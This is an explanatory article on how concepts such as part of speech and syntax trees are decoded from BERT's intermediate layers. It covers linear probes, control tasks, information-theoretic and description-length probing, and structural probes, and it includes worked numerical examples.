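# Linear decodability of concepts in the intermediate layers of masked language models

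## Masked language models and what it means to decode a concept linearly

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict words hidden from a text, using the words on both sides. The best-known is BERT, which researchers at Google released in October 2018. BERT represents each *token* of the input (a word or a fragment of a word) as a vector, which each layer updates in turn. The smaller version of the model has twelve layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. A *hidden state* is the vector for one token position at the output of one layer.

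The hidden state for "dogs" halfway up the stack may carry the fact that the word is a noun, that it is plural, or that it is the subject of a verb. Roughly speaking, such a concept is linearly decodable if weighted sums of the hidden state's 768 numbers are enough to read it off. Researchers prefer weighted sums because they can't compute much. A powerful classifier could learn for itself which words are nouns, so its success would be poor evidence about BERT. When a weighted sum works, BERT has presumably done most of the computing already. Most of the experiments on BERT date from 2019 to 2024, and many of them test how much a successful weighted sum proves.

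### Training on hidden words

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, illustrate the training task with the sentence "my dog is hairy". Their procedure picks 15% of token positions at random; suppose it picks "hairy". Most of the time (80%) a special token, [MASK], takes the word's place and the input becomes "my dog is [MASK]". In 10% of cases a random word goes in instead, as in "my dog is apple", and in the remaining 10% the sentence stays as it was. Whichever happens, BERT outputs a probability for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "hairy". A probability of 0.02 costs 3.9, a probability of 0.5 only 0.7. Positions that the procedure did not pick add nothing to this loss. (BERT also trained on a second task, judging whether one passage really followed another.)

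Masking is necessary because BERT uses the words on both sides of the one it predicts. A left-to-right model such as OpenAI's GPT predicts each word only from the words before it, so the input for a prediction never includes the answer. In BERT, every position draws on every other, so after a few layers, information about an unmasked word would leak into the prediction of that word.

Devlin and colleagues added the 10% rules because [MASK] never appears in the ordinary text that people later feed to BERT, and they wanted to reduce this mismatch. The rules also affect BERT's hidden states. Any visible word might be a random replacement or a word that BERT must predict, so the model has to maintain a useful, context-based vector at every position, not just at the [MASK] tokens.

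### One masked position, layer by layer

In BERT, the first vector for the gap in "my dog is [MASK]" is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position in the sequence, and one for its segment (BERT can take two passages at once, and the segment marks which one the token belongs to). The token vector for [MASK] is the same whatever word it hides, so at this stage the vector at the masked position contains no information about the hidden word, "hairy".

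BERT-base has 12 layers, 768 numbers per vector and 110 million parameters; BERT-large has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per vector and 340 million parameters. Each layer contains two sub-layers from the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

The attention sub-layer moves information between positions. BERT-base has twelve attention heads per layer. Each head uses learned matrices to compute a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from the vector at every position $i$, and its output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

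$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, 64 in BERT-base, and the softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. If the query at the gap matches the key at "dog", the value from "dog" gets a large weight, which is how the masked position gains information about dogs. Another learned matrix combines the twelve heads' outputs into one vector of 768 numbers.

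The feed-forward sub-layer processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768.

Neither sub-layer simply overwrites what it receives. A *residual connection* adds the sub-layer's input to its output, and layer normalization then rescales the sum:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{LN}\big(x + \mathrm{Attention}(x)\big), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{LN}\big(\tilde{x} + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

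*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls this order "Post-LN". Because BERT uses it, each of its hidden states is the direct output of a normalization.

Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced that operation in *Layer Normalization* (2016). In plain words, it takes one vector, shifts its numbers so that their average is zero, stretches or shrinks them so that their spread is one, and then applies a learned scale and a learned shift to each coordinate. As *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) sets it out, with $\mu$ for the average of the vector's own $d$ numbers, $\sigma^2$ for their variance and $\epsilon$ for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

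$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_i$$

Before applying its learned scale and shift, layer normalization maps both (2, 4, 6, 8) and (20, 40, 60, 80) to about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). It preserves the pattern across coordinates but removes the difference in overall size.

### Masked positions and visible tokens

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a hidden state comes from context and how much from the token at that position. They split the output of an attention block (attention, residual connection and layer normalization together) exactly into a part from the other positions, which is the context, and a part from the position itself. They then divided the length of the context part by the sum of the two lengths.

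On Wikipedia text, the average context share in BERT-base was 18.8%. Attention weights alone would give 97.1%, which is misleading because it ignores the residual connection. In the middle and deep layers, the context share was 19–30% at masked positions, compared with 15–20% over all tokens.

Vector length does not measure the amount of information, and the analysis leaves out the feed-forward sub-layers. A fifth per layer can also add up to a lot over twelve layers. Still, the direction of the result makes sense given the training task. For most visible tokens, the best prediction is the word already there, so keeping it helps, whereas a masked position has no word to keep.

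A decoding result therefore means different things at visible and masked positions. The hidden state at a visible "dog" starts from the vector for "dog" and largely preserves it. A classifier that predicts "noun" from that state may be using little more than the word's identity, since "dog" is nearly always a noun. If a classifier predicts "adjective" at the masked position in "my dog is [MASK]", that information can only have come from the context. The context supports a range of candidates ("hairy", "hungry", "old"), so the hidden state at a masked position is better evidence about which words would fit than about which word was removed.

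### The prediction head

After the last layer, the hidden state $x$ at the masked position enters the *prediction head*, the module that turns it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, write out the equations for BERT:

$$x' = \mathrm{GELU}(xW + b)$$

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x')\,E + c\big)$$

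$W$ is a learned 768 × 768 matrix and $b$ a learned bias. $E$ is the *unembedding*, which holds one vector per vocabulary token (BERT reuses its input token embeddings for this), and $c$ holds one bias number per token. The score for "hairy" is therefore the dot product of $\mathrm{LN}(x')$ with the vector for "hairy", plus a constant. GPT-2, the left-to-right model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a simpler head:

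$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)\,E\big)$$

Unlike GPT-2, BERT has an extra step that applies the GELU, a function also used in BERT's feed-forward sub-layers. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines it as $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution falls below $z$. Large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged, large negative numbers come out near zero, and numbers in between shrink by varying amounts: 2 becomes 1.95, 1 becomes 0.84, −1 becomes −0.16, and −2 becomes −0.05. The GELU is not linear, because a linear function's outputs for 1 and −1 would add up to zero, while the GELU's add up to 0.68.

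Layer normalization isn't linear either, because the number it divides by depends on the vector. But it divides all 768 coordinates by the same number, so the distortion is mild. GELU applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, after $W$ has mixed them, so a flat boundary between two words' scores just before the unembedding may correspond to a curved one in the last hidden state.

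### Linear probes

The standard tool for reading hidden states is the *linear probe*. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it for image classifiers. They freeze the network, collect the vectors $h$ from one layer together with a label $y$ for each, and fit

$$\hat{p}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

by choosing the $W$ and $b$ (the probe's own, unrelated to those in BERT's head) that minimize the cross-entropy loss over $N$ examples:

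$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \hat{p}_{y_n}(h_n)$$

This is the same kind of loss that BERT trains on, with human labels such as "noun" in place of the missing word. Training the probe doesn't change the network, and Alain and Bengio compare the probe to a thermometer. The fitting problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a bad local minimum. A *nonlinear probe* puts at least one hidden layer between the vector and the label, so its fit has no such guarantee.

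This worked example uses six nouns with invented two-coordinate hidden states, listed below. With only two classes, the probe reduces to $\hat{p}(\text{plural}) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where the score is $s = w \cdot h + b$. Here, $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = -4.5$.

| Hidden state | Label | Score | Probability of "plural" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | singular | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| (2, 1) | singular | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
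| (1, 2) | singular | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| (4, 2) | plural | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| (2, 4) | plural | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| (4, 4) | plural | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The line where the two coordinates sum to 4.5 puts every noun on its correct side, and the average loss is 0.15. Doubling $w$ and $b$ doesn't move the line, but it cuts the loss to 0.03. On data like these, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, so in practice people stop training early or penalize large weights.

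A probe's accuracy measures how conveniently information is formatted for the probe, not how much information there is. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the error on held-out photographs fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth, even though no layer can contain information about the photograph that the layers below it lacked. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw code of the image file. The code contains everything that the photograph does, but a person can recognize the danger only from the photograph.

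BERT's layers can add information at a single position, because attention brings it in from other positions, even though they can't add any to the sentence as a whole. So when a probe at a masked position is more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 2, the information may have arrived after layer 2, or it may already have been there in a form that no weighted sum could recover. We can't tell which from accuracy alone.

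### Separable samples and decodable concepts

The six nouns above are *linearly separable*, meaning that a hyperplane (in two dimensions, a line) divides the classes without error. This doesn't guarantee that the same line will separate other nouns. Suppose we add a singular noun at (3, 1) and a plural noun at (2, 2). Both score −0.5, so the probe classifies both as singular, and its accuracy falls from 100% on the original six nouns to 50% on the two new ones.

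In high dimensions, separability is almost no evidence, because a small sample is almost always separable. For example, suppose one class consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other of (0, 1) and (1, 0). No line can separate the two classes. But if we add a third coordinate that is 1 for the point (1, 1) and 0 for the others, then $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ equals 0 for both points of the first class and 1 for both points of the second, so a plane separates them. Any third coordinate would work if it kept the four points from all lying in one plane, and almost every choice does.

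The general argument is simple algebra. To separate $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, it is enough to solve

$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

with $y_i = +1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. There are $n$ equations and $d + 1$ unknowns. If $n$ is at most $d + 1$ and the points don't sit in some special alignment, a solution exists *for every possible labelling*. In BERT-base that covers any 769 hidden states in general position. Label them by coin flip and a hyperplane will still divide heads from tails. Somewhat larger samples often separate too, since the scores only need the right sign and not the exact value. Alain and Bengio warn about the same danger: a probe with too many features can fit random labels, and then its measurements mean nothing.

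*Linear decodability* is the more demanding notion. A concept is linearly decodable from a hidden state if a linear probe predicts it better than stated baselines on data that the probe was not trained on. Baselines are necessary because, if 90% of the nouns in a corpus are singular, a probe that always predicts "singular" scores 90% without using any information from the hidden state. A concept can also be linearly decodable without being linearly separable. For example, if a probe classifies 95% of unseen nouns correctly against a baseline of 60%, the concept is decodable even if no hyperplane separates the whole sample.

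Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of this sort is only well defined once it names a model, a location inside the model, a feature, and a distribution of data. In their definition, a feature $y$ has a linear representation at a given location if some $W$ and $b$ keep the expected loss below a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

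The expectation is over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, not a fixed sample, which rules out the coin-flip trick. But a probe that always predicts "singular" can still pass if $\varepsilon$ allows 10% error, so a separate comparison with baselines is still needed.

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the feature is labelled. Lee and colleagues cite 2023 work by Nanda and others on a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes on this model reached only 62–75% accuracy when the discs were labelled "black" or "white", but 99% when they were labelled "my disc" or "your disc". A failed linear probe is therefore evidence only about the labelling it tested, and a different labelling or a nonlinear probe might still succeed.

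### Three claims about linearity

People who say that BERT represents something "linearly" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The most common claim is that a linear probe recovers the concept. The probe predicts a human-defined label, such as a word's part of speech or its position in a syntax tree, and researchers measure its accuracy on unseen text.

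Another claim is that BERT's prediction head can recover the model's final prediction from an intermediate layer with the help of a linear map. To test this, the experimenter takes a hidden state from, say, layer 6, applies a learned linear map (a *translator*) that converts it to the form the head expects, and checks whether the head then gives roughly the same answer as the full model. The test uses no human labels. If it succeeds, the transformation from layer 6 to the last layer is close to linear for the purpose of this prediction. It doesn't follow that a hyperplane in layer 6 picks out the missing word, because the head includes a GELU, which is nonlinear.

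The strongest claim is that BERT uses the information that can be decoded linearly. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and point out that a probe can only test whether the representation has formed. A hidden state may contain decodable information that the prediction doesn't depend on. Testing for use requires an intervention. In "the dogs near the tree [MASK] barking", one would find the direction that encodes the subject's number, flip it from plural to singular in the hidden states, run the remaining layers, and check whether "is" becomes more probable than "are". If the prediction doesn't change, the model may not use that direction, or it may also encode number somewhere the intervention missed. If the prediction does change, the experimenter still has to check that the edit changed only number in the hidden state.

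## Part of speech in BERT, and how much of a probe's accuracy belongs to the probe

A word's part of speech is its grammatical category, such as noun, verb or adjective. It is convenient to look for in BERT because large hand-labelled corpora exist and the right label sometimes depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love dogs". A linear probe on BERT's middle layers gets about 97% of the labels right. This figure is hard to interpret, because a probe that ignored context and learned only each word's usual label would already do well.

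### Accuracy layer by layer

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, froze BERT-base and BERT-large and trained a separate linear probe on each layer. They used two human-labeled corpora, the Penn Treebank (newspaper text) and the English Web Treebank (blogs, reviews, emails). When BERT split a word into fragments, they used the hidden state of the last fragment. No words were masked, so the results apply only to visible tokens. The linear probes on BERT-base scored as follows.

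| Layer | Penn Treebank accuracy (%) | English Web Treebank accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input vectors) | 89.99 | 86.77 |
| 1 | 93.80 | 90.58 |
| 2 | 95.76 | 93.72 |
| 4 | 96.57 | 94.58 |
| 6 | 96.95 | 95.15 |
| 8 | 96.80 | 95.21 |
| 10 | 96.54 | 94.51 |
| 12 | 96.09 | 93.86 |

At layer 0, attention has not yet moved information between positions, so the probe can use only the token itself and its place in the sequence. It still reaches 90% accuracy on the newspaper text, about the same as a linear probe on GloVe (90.49%), an older set of word vectors that ignore context. Context therefore adds about seven points, cutting the error rate from 10% to 3%. More than four fifths of the improvement comes in the first two layers.

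Accuracy peaks at layer 6 on one corpus and layer 8 on the other, but the peak is slight. From layer 4 to layer 11, the newspaper scores stay within 0.6 points of each other. BERT-large peaks more clearly. Its accuracy on the newspaper text reaches 96.73% at layers 13 and 14, then drops to 92.60% at layer 24, almost the same as at layer 1. Liu and colleagues suspect that because a vector of fixed size has limited room, layers that specialize in the training task lose features that are more general. They tested this on variants of ELMo, an earlier language model, not on BERT.

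Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, measured how many layers a probe needs before it gets a label right. Their probe was nonlinear, a small multilayer perceptron, and it read a weighted mixture of layers:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The weights $s_\ell$ are positive, sum to one, and train together with the probe. Tenney and colleagues gave one probe layer 0 only, another layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in score when layer $\ell$ joins the mixture, the "expected layer" for a task is

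$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Part of speech came earliest, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was the same in both sizes of BERT.

The two studies measure different things, so "earliest" does not conflict with a peak in the middle layers. As a rough check, we can put Liu and colleagues' newspaper scores for BERT-base into the expected-layer formula, using the best score up to each layer as the cumulative score. This gives an expected layer of 1.8, even though the best single layer is 6. Most words get the right label in the first layers, and a few hard cases improve slowly after that.

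One hard case in Tenney and colleagues' data is "china today blacked out a cnn interview" (their version of BERT ignores capitals). With only the lower layers available, the probe labels "today" a common noun. When higher layers are added, the probe changes the label to proper noun, because "china today" is the name of a television network. Such cases are rare. The probe already had 89% of the labels correct at layer 0.

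### Random labels as a control

The hidden state at a visible token largely preserves the word's identity, and a probe's training set contains tens of thousands of labelled sentences. The probe could therefore memorize each word's part of speech, such as "dog" as a noun and "quickly" as an adverb. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can do this.

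They start with the vocabulary of the Penn Treebank, which uses 45 part-of-speech tags. Each distinct word draws one tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. "Dog" might draw "adverb" and "quickly" might draw "plural noun". They then relabel the whole corpus, so that every "dog" in the training and test sentences is an adverb regardless of context. Finally, they train a fresh probe of the same design on the new labels and compute

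$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

The random labels are unrelated to grammar. To predict them, a probe has to identify each word and memorize the label assigned to it. It has no basis for predicting the labels of words that did not occur in training.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
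| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These figures come from the first layer of ELMo, which is not a masked language model. It combines two recurrent networks, one that predicts each word from the words before it and one that predicts it from the words after it. The argument also applies to BERT, but these figures can't be assumed to hold there.

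With ELMo, the large hidden layer improves accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones, so nearly all of the extra capacity is used to memorize. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't help, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did.

But the linear probe also memorizes a great deal. It gets 71% of a meaningless dictionary right, which weakens the usual case for linear probes, that a weighted sum can't do much by itself. A probe for 45 tags computes 45 weighted sums, so on BERT-base's vectors of 768 numbers it has 34,605 adjustable parameters. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units would bring the total to over 800,000. The rank-10 version first compresses the hidden state to ten weighted sums, then computes all 45 scores from those. It loses only 0.2 points on the real labels, so ELMo's part-of-speech information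 fits into very few directions.

The control measures how much a probe could memorize. The probe may have learned the real labels through an easier rule than memorization, so a selectivity of 26 doesn't mean that 26 points of accuracy come from the model and 71 from the probe.

Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. A linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The second layer's accuracy is also barely above the 96.3% for a randomly initialized network on top of ELMo's word vectors, but that network's selectivity is only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang attribute the second layer's higher selectivity to word identity being harder to read there, so the probe has to rely more on other information. Differences of a few tenths of a point between layers 4 and 11 in the BERT table could likewise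 reflect how easily the probe can recognize words. Liu and colleagues published six months before control tasks existed, so they could not use them to check this.

Control tasks also have a problem. The random label depends only on the word, which the hidden state encodes, so in a sense the hidden state encodes the random label too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a prompt-based probe, which scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same study suggested the opposite.

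Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a part-of-speech control task in the same way. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) define linear decodability as selectivity. Part of speech is one of their twelve concepts, but they study Pythia models, which predict text from left to right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats low selectivity as inconclusive because we can't tell whether the probe used the concept or something incidental. That seems to me the right way to read the ELMo figures. None of this newer work should be taken as a test of recent masked models such as ModernBERT.

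### Why no layer can know more than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between "the model encodes it" and "the probe learned it". They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the number of bits that a hidden state $R$ provides about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before we see the hidden state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but the average loss of any probe $q$ is at least as large, so

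$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Selectivity is the wrong criterion on this view, because a lookup table would do best on a control task. Choosing probes that are bad at lookup therefore penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language.

The argument then turns against probing itself. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence $S$ and nothing else. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that computation on $S$ can't add information about $T$:

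$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two sentences ever produce exactly the same hidden state. This is plausible for vectors of real numbers, and it means that an ideal probe could recover the whole sentence from one hidden state. The two sides are then equal. A perfect probe would measure how well English sentences determine parts of speech, rather than anything about BERT. Its results would also be the same for layer 1 and layer 12, since every position can access the whole sentence from the first attention step.

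Real probes are not perfect, and the experiments show it. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep multilayer perceptrons on the multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, and compared it with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about the label was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT, so context was worth 0.16 bits. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits *worse*, which is impossible for the true quantities, because a contextual hidden state also identifies the word. The probes had simply failed to extract everything from limited data. (The comparison is also a little hard on BERT, since one multilingual model was up against a separate fastText model for each language.)

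Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should study *ease of extraction*, and leave open how to define it.

### Information that a linear reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a definition a few weeks earlier. They first fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader can use, and then measure uncertainty by the lowest average loss within that family:

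$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest loss without access to the hidden state. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the result is ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors, the result measures how much of the information a linear predictor can use, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls "linearly usable" information.

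Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Suppose the four points from earlier that no line could separate are equally likely. The best linear predictor gives each class a probability of 50%, so its loss is one bit and the usable information is zero. The points became separable when we added a third coordinate, the product of the first two. With that coordinate, the loss can come as close to zero as we like, so the usable information is one bit.

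This answers the data-processing objection. Layer 6 of BERT can't contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does, but a linear probe may be able to extract more of that information from layer 6 than from the sentence itself. What we measure therefore depends on the restriction to linear probes, and a deeper probe would measure something else.

Usable information doesn't distinguish what a probe gets from context from what it gets by memorizing each word's part of speech. If a linear probe can identify the word "dog" from the hidden state and has learned that "dog" is a noun, that counts as usable information. To measure what context adds, we need to know how much the hidden state improves predictions beyond what the word alone allows. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* describes a conditional version of the measure that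 does this, and Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with fastText has the same purpose.

### Counting the cost of learning

Usable information depends on the best predictor in a family, however many examples it takes to find it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the cost of the search. Their measure comes from data compression. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe $p$, an efficient code needs

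$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits, which is the usual probe loss added up over all the labels, with logarithms to base 2. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, and training it requires the labels.

The *online code* gets round this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels with no probe at all, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. With blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ for the probe after training on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

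$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here is an invented example with 16 tags and 800 words, for two layers on which the probe ends up equally good.

| Words in the block | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (no probe) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 101–200 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 201–400 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
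| 401–800 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total bits | 870 | 1,260 |

A standard probe trained on all the data might not distinguish the two layers. The code is shorter for layer A because the probe needed fewer examples there. Voita and Titov argue that code length captures both a probe's quality and the effort needed to achieve it, and they report more stable results than with standard probes.

Description length also penalizes a probe that memorizes a tag for each word, because it has to learn the words one at a time, while a general rule such as "nouns lie on this side of the hyperplane" needs few examples. Hewitt and Liang's experiments support this, since their part-of-speech probes became more selective when they cut the training set to 10% or 1% of its sentences. The penalty is only partial, because a few hundred common words make up a large part of any text, and a probe can learn their tags quickly.

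The method is also used outside the study of grammar. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses the online code in work on removing demographic information from text representations, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probes to study how models use context.

### Concepts that occur together

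Even a selective probe with a short code may rely on the wrong concept. Nouns often follow "the", so if a hidden state encodes the previous word, a probe can use that to predict "noun", whether or not BERT has anything like a category of nouns. A control with random labels doesn't rule this out, because it tests only for memorization of the word itself.

In *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) address the problem by reversing the direction of prediction. A probe predicts one concept from the hidden state, while their method predicts the distance between two hidden states from many concepts at once, to help separate the effects of correlated concepts.

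They generated sentences from templates, choosing them so that most features would not be strongly correlated, and took one vector per sentence from each layer of BERT: the hidden state of [CLS], a special token at the start of the input. For each pair of sentences $i$ and $j$, they listed the features on which the two differ. In the version they fitted, the predicted squared distance is a sum of non-negative weights:

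$$D_{ij}^2 = \sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{1}[f(i) \ne f(j)]$$

"He smiles" and "He smiled" differ in tense, so the predicted distance between them is $w_{\text{tense}}$. "He smiles" and "I smiled" differ in tense and person, so it is $w_{\text{tense}} + w_{\text{person}}$. The fitting procedure chooses the weights whose predictions best match the actual distances. To measure how much a feature matters, Jalouzot and colleagues shuffle its values while preserving its correlations with the other features, and check how much worse the predictions become. If a feature is only correlated with another that matters, shuffling it should barely worsen the predictions.

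On short sentences, clause type ("He smiles" versus "Who smiles?") was the strongest feature in every layer, followed by subject type ("He" versus "The boy"). Tense peaked at layer 5, and person became significant only from layer 7. The order was the same in 25 more BERT models trained from different random seeds. In an untrained BERT, the profiles stayed largely flat across layers. Jalouzot and colleagues report that their method is less prone to false positives than decoding.

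This doesn't directly correct the part-of-speech figures, because the study describes whole sentences through [CLS], whereas Liu and colleagues probed individual words. The study also compares only the features that the experimenters listed, and it measures distance, which is a different property from decodability. Suppose one of BERT's 768 coordinates is always 0.1 for singular nouns and −0.1 for plural ones, while the others vary much more. A linear probe could read grammatical number perfectly, but number would have almost no effect on the distances between hidden states.

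## Syntax trees in BERT: distances under a linear map

Syntax links words to each other, unlike a part of speech, which belongs to a single word. In a dependency tree, every word except the root (usually the main verb) attaches to another word, its head. In "the dog outside barked loudly", "the" and "outside" attach to "dog", while "dog" and "loudly" attach to "barked". A probe that classifies hidden states one at a time has no obvious way to output such a tree.

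Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, avoided this problem by representing the tree as distances between words, where the distance is the number of links on the path between them. "Outside" and "barked" are adjacent in the sentence but two links apart in the tree. The distances determine the whole undirected tree, because two words share a link exactly when the distance between them is 1.

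*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's blog post on the paper, gives a reason why a language model might need this information. "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef, not the store, was out of food. In the tree, "was" is one link from "chef" and four from "store".

### The structural probe

The probe is a matrix $B$ that multiplies hidden states. It has one column for each number in the hidden state, and the experimenter chooses the number of rows. The predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$ is a squared length:

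$$\hat{d}_{ij} = \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$$

BERT stays frozen. Training adjusts $B$ to bring the predictions close to the true distances $d_{ij}$ in a corpus of hand-parsed sentences, where sentence $s$ has $|s|$ words:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \big|\, d_{ij} - \hat{d}_{ij} \,\big|$$

The same $B$ has to work for every sentence.

We turn the predicted distances into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm finds it by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link between a connected word and an unconnected one.

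Suppose multiplication by $B$ places the five example words at these invented positions: "barked" (0, 0, 0, 0), "dog" (1.1, 0, 0, 0), "loudly" (0, 0.9, 0, 0), "the" (1.1, 0, 0.8, 0) and "outside" (0.7, 0, 0, 0.9).

| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, dog | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| dog, outside | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| dog, barked | 1 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| barked, loudly | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
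| the, outside | 2 | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| the, barked | 2 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| dog, loudly | 2 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| outside, barked | 2 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| the, loudly | 3 | 2.66 | 0.34 |
| outside, loudly | 3 | 2.11 | 0.89 |

The errors add up to 3.28. The loss counts each pair in both orders and divides by 25, so this sentence contributes 0.26. Starting from "the", Prim's algorithm adds "dog" (0.64), then "outside" (0.97). It then attaches "barked" to "dog" (1.21) rather than to "outside" (1.30). Finally, it attaches "loudly" to "barked", which completes the correct tree.

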